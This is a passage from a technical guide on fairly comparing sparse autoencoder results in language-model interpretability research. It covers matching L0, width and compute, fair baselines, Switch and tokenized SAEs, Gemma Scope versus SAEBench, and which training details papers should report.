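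TPP measures how much deleting latents changes a classifier's accuracy, and the random model's classifiers were less accurate to begin with. Probes on the raw activations reached 84% in the random model and 94% in the trained one. The random model's TPP score therefore doesn't mean that its concepts were better separated. TPP scores for Gemma and Llama could also differ because their classifiers start at different accuracies, though probably by less.

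Trends are safer to compare than scores. If absorption rises with width in both Gemma and Llama, the two results support each other even though a score of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in both models.

### What to hold equal

SAEs that differ in width or type cannot be matched in every other respect. For example, a wider SAE uses more compute per token, so it cannot match a narrower one in both training tokens and compute. Which properties to match depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

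| Held equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Which method makes better use of a given number of latents? | compute, share of dead latents |
| L0 | Which describes a token better with a given number of active latents? | width, compute |
| Tokens | What does each SAE learn from the same amount of text? | compute, closeness to convergence |
| Compute | Which SAE is best for a fixed training budget? | width or tokens |
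| Convergence | Which SAE is best if training can last as long as it needs to? | tokens, compute |

Switch SAEs show how much this choice can matter. A Switch SAE consists of several TopK SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to just one of them. Adding experts therefore adds latents with almost no extra compute per token.

Mudide and colleagues compared Switch SAEs with a TopK SAE of 24,576 latents in two ways:

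| Held equal | Switch SAE | Result compared with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per token | 2 to 8 experts with 24,576 latents each | better reconstruction |
| Width | 16 to 128 experts that share 24,576 latents | slightly worse reconstruction |

At equal width, Switch SAEs performed worse than TopK SAEs but used 16 to 128 times less compute, and they mostly outperformed ReLU and Gated SAEs. In a separate set of runs with $k = 32$, they often matched the error of TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.

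Mudide and colleagues attribute the Switch SAEs' higher error at equal width to duplicate latents. If two experts receive activations containing the same feature, each needs its own latent for it. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while the TopK SAEs had practically none. The gap in error narrowed as the SAEs got wider.

The Switch SAE is therefore the better choice for someone who wants the best reconstruction from a fixed amount of training compute. It may not suit someone who plans to label every latent, because the version with eight experts has 196,608 latents, some of them duplicates. The reduction in compute also applies only to the SAE. Running GPT-2 small as far as layer 8 takes very roughly half as many operations as training the TopK SAE on the resulting activations. If the trainer generates new activations for each run,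 a 128-fold reduction in the SAE's operations cuts the total by a factor of only about three.

### Reconstruction scores need a matching L0

Principal component analysis (PCA) can reconstruct activations perfectly if it keeps every component. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) includes this version as a baseline. Its L0 for Gemma 2 2B is about 2,304, the full number of dimensions, so its perfect score doesn't show how well PCA would reconstruct activations with 50 components.

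The same problem is harder to see when both methods are SAEs. In the replay study, the JumpReLU SAE left 26% less variance unexplained than the BatchTopK SAE (EV of 0.763 against 0.680), but its L0 was about 100 instead of 32.

When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$, and therefore L0, from 32 to 80 in TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the unexplained variance fell by 29%. JumpReLU's higher L0 could therefore account for its whole advantage. Training BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 100$ on the same Llama activations would test this.

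L0 has to match for other measures too. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, L0 affected sensitivity to rare features far more than width did.

### Giving the baseline a fair chance

Researchers who propose a new SAE design also choose what to compare it with. Gated SAEs calculate whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active, which avoids the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty. Training them takes up to 50% more compute per step than training ReLU SAEs of the same width, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still reconstructed better at the same L0, and their advantage was larger when the widths were equal.

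An appendix to the same paper instead lists the Gated SAEs as wider. If that were right, they would have had more latents than the baseline and more than twice its compute. The main text is probably correct, since it repeats the widths several times and explains why they were chosen. A table with the width of every SAE would have made clear which was wider.

The choice of learning rate can also make a comparison unfair, because a researcher may try dozens of settings while developing a new method, then run the baseline once with a default. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided this on their smallest language model by searching for the best learning rate for the ReLU baseline and using the same rate for the Gated SAEs. For the two larger models, they rescaled the baseline's loss and changed its learning rate, saw no noticeable difference, and did not search further.

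Using identical settings for everything can favour one side of a comparison. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trained all of its transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, on 3.2 billion tokens with the same learning rate, whatever their size or activation function. Google DeepMind also used a single learning rate for widths from 16k to 1 million, although by Gao and colleagues' rule the highest usable rate for the widest SAEs is an eighth of that for the narrowest. It is fairer to give each method the same number of attempts at finding good settings.

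*Cross-Layer TopK* justifies its token budget by noting that the loss had levelled off. That is weak evidence of convergence, because the learning rate falls steadily to a tenth of its peak during the run, which can flatten the loss curve by itself. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw their loss curves level off after just over a billion tokens, while Google DeepMind trained SAEs of similar width on 8 billion.

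Sometimes it isn't clear how many latents an SAE has. A tokenized SAE adds a lookup table to an ordinary SAE, with one vector for each word or fragment in the language model's vocabulary, so the SAE doesn't have to use latents to represent the current token. With 6,000 ordinary latents and a vocabulary of 50,000, it has 6,000 or 56,000 latents, depending on whether you count the table's vectors.

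A tokenized SAE can reasonably be compared with a baseline of equal compute or equal width. Looking up a vector takes almost no compute, so an equal-compute baseline would have about 6,000 latents. An equal-width baseline would need about 56,000, counting the lookup vectors. The tokenized SAE's $k$ should also be one lower than the baseline's, because the lookup table always contributes one vector.

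Such a dispute can be hard to settle with existing runs, as an informal online exchange about this method shows. A developer of tokenized SAEs reported that one with a small set of ordinary latents beat a normal SAE with eight times as many. But the normal SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was improving slightly faster near the end, so more training might have helped it catch up. The tokenized SAE was also at a disadvantage, because a bug had kept its lookup table at its starting values. A commenter proposed a new test with 300 million tokens and nearly equal numbers of directions, which would correct both problems.

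### A shared protocol for five types of SAE

*Beyond Token Scale* keeps more settings equal than most studies do. It trains five types of SAE on the same layer of the same language model, with 65,536 latents, $k = 128$, the same learning-rate schedule and the same billion tokens in the same order. Two of the types encode single tokens. The other three encode the average activation of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both.

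Raw EV can't rank these SAEs because predicting unseen text is harder than reconstructing the input. The study therefore divides each SAE's EV by that of a reference with the same input and target:

$$\text{relative EV} = \frac{\text{EV of the SAE}}{\text{EV of the reference}}.$$

For Cross-Chunk, the reference is an ordinary neural network without a sparsity limit, which reached an EV of 0.677, so a Cross-Chunk SAE with an EV of 0.61 would have a relative EV of 0.90. For Mean-Chunk, the reference is a perfect copy of the input, so its relative EV of 0.938 is also its EV.

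The relative score measures how close an SAE comes to a standard for its own task, so it also depends on how good that standard is. If someone trained a better reference network for Cross-Chunk, the same SAE would get a lower score.

Token-level and chunk-level SAEs also get different numbers of training examples from the same amount of text. A billion tokens give a token-level SAE a billion activations, but they give a chunk-level SAE only about 5 million, one per chunk, which is about 200 times fewer. The sparsity limits differ too. On a passage of 128 tokens, a token-level SAE can activate 128 latents for each token, while a chunk-level SAE can activate 128 for the whole passage.

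The study's results can still help in choosing which type to train on a given collection of text. A language model judged that 34.8% of sampled Mean-Chunk latents represented a concept rather than a surface pattern such as a fixed phrase, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. But the experiment can't show how much of this difference comes from averaging over chunks rather than from the different number of examples or the tighter sparsity limit.

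The study's confidence intervals account for the choice of latents and test passages but not for variation between training seeds, because each method has only one selected checkpoint. A twofold difference between methods is unlikely to be a seed effect, but a smaller one could be, such as 70.6% for Cross-Chunk and 67.8% for the best token-level SAE on a test of whether similar documents have similar codes.

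### Gemma Scope and SAEBench side by side

A Gemma Scope SAE and a JumpReLU SAE from SAEBench can have almost identical descriptions even though their recipes differ in many ways. For example, both can have 65,536 latents, reconstruct the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and use activations rescaled to the same average length.

| | Gemma Scope | SAEBench |
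|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Training text | same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining | the Pile |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Number of updates | about 1.95 million | about 244,000 |
| Highest learning rate | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Rise of the sparsity penalty | 10,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Activations shuffled together | about 1 million | 250,000 |
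| Test text in its own report | pretraining mix, 1,024-token passages | OpenWebText, 128-token passages |
| Main reconstruction score | increase in loss | loss recovered |

The scores in the two original reports are not comparable, because the differences in the last two rows alone could change the scores. Karvonen and colleagues get comparable scores by running Gemma Scope SAEs through SAEBench, which evaluates both SAEs with the same text, passage length, special-token rule and formula, and runs the same tests on both, including absorption and probing. SAEBench also measures L0 again on the common text, since the value listed with a Gemma Scope SAE may not apply to OpenWebText.

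The common test is not perfectly neutral, because its automated interpretability score uses passages from the Pile, which the SAEBench SAEs were trained on and the Gemma Scope SAEs were not. Rerunning it on longer passages from text that neither team used for training would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of passages.

The two SAEs will probably still have different L0 values. Suppose the Gemma Scope SAE has an L0 of 70 and recovers 98.6% of the loss, while SAEBench has one SAE with an L0 of 40 that recovers 97.5% and another with an L0 of 80 that recovers 98.5%. On a logarithmic scale, 70 is 81% of the way from 40 to 80. An SAEBench SAE with an L0 of 70 should therefore recover about

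$$97.5 + 0.81 \times (98.5 - 97.5) \approx 98.3\%.$$

The gap is then 0.3 percentage points, rather than the 1.1 from a comparison with the sparser SAE. Whether 0.3 is meaningful depends on how much the score varies across repeated evaluations.

After these corrections, some conclusions hold and others don't:

| Conclusion | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| One of these two SAEs reconstructs OpenWebText better at the same L0 | Yes, if the gap is larger than the evaluation noise |
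| One team's recipe is better | Not from one SAE per recipe, because another seed might reverse the result |
| Sixteen times as many tokens made Gemma Scope better | No, because the text, learning rate and batch size changed too |
| JumpReLU is better than TopK, based on Gemma Scope's JumpReLU and SAEBench's TopK | No, but SAEBench's own JumpReLU and TopK SAEs allow a fair test |
| Wider SAEs reconstruct better but have more absorption | Yes, because most SAE types in both suites show it separately |

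Google DeepMind started all the Gemma Scope SAEs from the same seed, so nobody can use them to measure the seed's effect. That would require training several SAEs with each recipe, each from a different seed.

The last conclusion is stronger because it holds in two suites that set the number of training tokens differently. SAEBench trained SAEs of every width on the same number of tokens, which leaves the wider ones further from convergence. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope's 65k-latent SAEs on twice as many tokens as its 16k-latent SAEs. By Gao and colleagues' estimate, equal convergence would take about 2.3 times as many, so those two widths are close to equally converged. Absorption increases with width in both suites, so neither way of setting the number of tokens is likely to be the cause. The argument is weaker for Gemma Scope's widest SAEs, which have 64 times as many latents as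 the narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens. By the same estimate, equal convergence would take about 12 times as many.

### A procedure for comparing two results

The right comparison depends on whether the claim is about two particular SAEs or about a choice, such as the SAE type or token budget. Someone who only needs to pick an SAE to download can ignore how the candidates were trained and test them on the intended task. To show that a choice caused a difference, the SAEs compared must differ only in that choice.

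Then go through the differences between the studies:

| Difference | What to do |
|---|---|
| Language model, layer or component | Don't compare the scores; compare trends within each study |
| Private weights or activations | Rely on published scores only if the tests match |
| Test text, passage length, special tokens or formula | Evaluate both SAEs again with the same test |
| L0 | Interpolate between SAEs with nearby values, or retrain if there are none |
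| Width, token budget, training text or learning rate | Retrain if the claim is about the effect of one of these or of the SAE type |
| Training seed | Train several SAEs per recipe if the claim is about the recipe |

Other researchers can follow this procedure only if a paper reports enough detail. At a minimum, it should include:

- the exact version of the language model, the component, and the layer, with a note on whether the count starts at 0 (as in Gemma Scope) or 1
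- the number of latents in each SAE and how many of them are live
- the token budget, the number of unique activations, the training text and the passage length
- the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, and how many settings the researchers tried for each method
- the L0 on the test text, next to every score
- the test text, its passage length and the treatment of special tokens
- the raw squared error and the variance, and the language model's loss with original, reconstructed and zeroed activations
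- the number of training seeds and the spread between them

Publishing the SAE's weights is even more useful than a complete list, because anyone with access to the language model can then run a new test.
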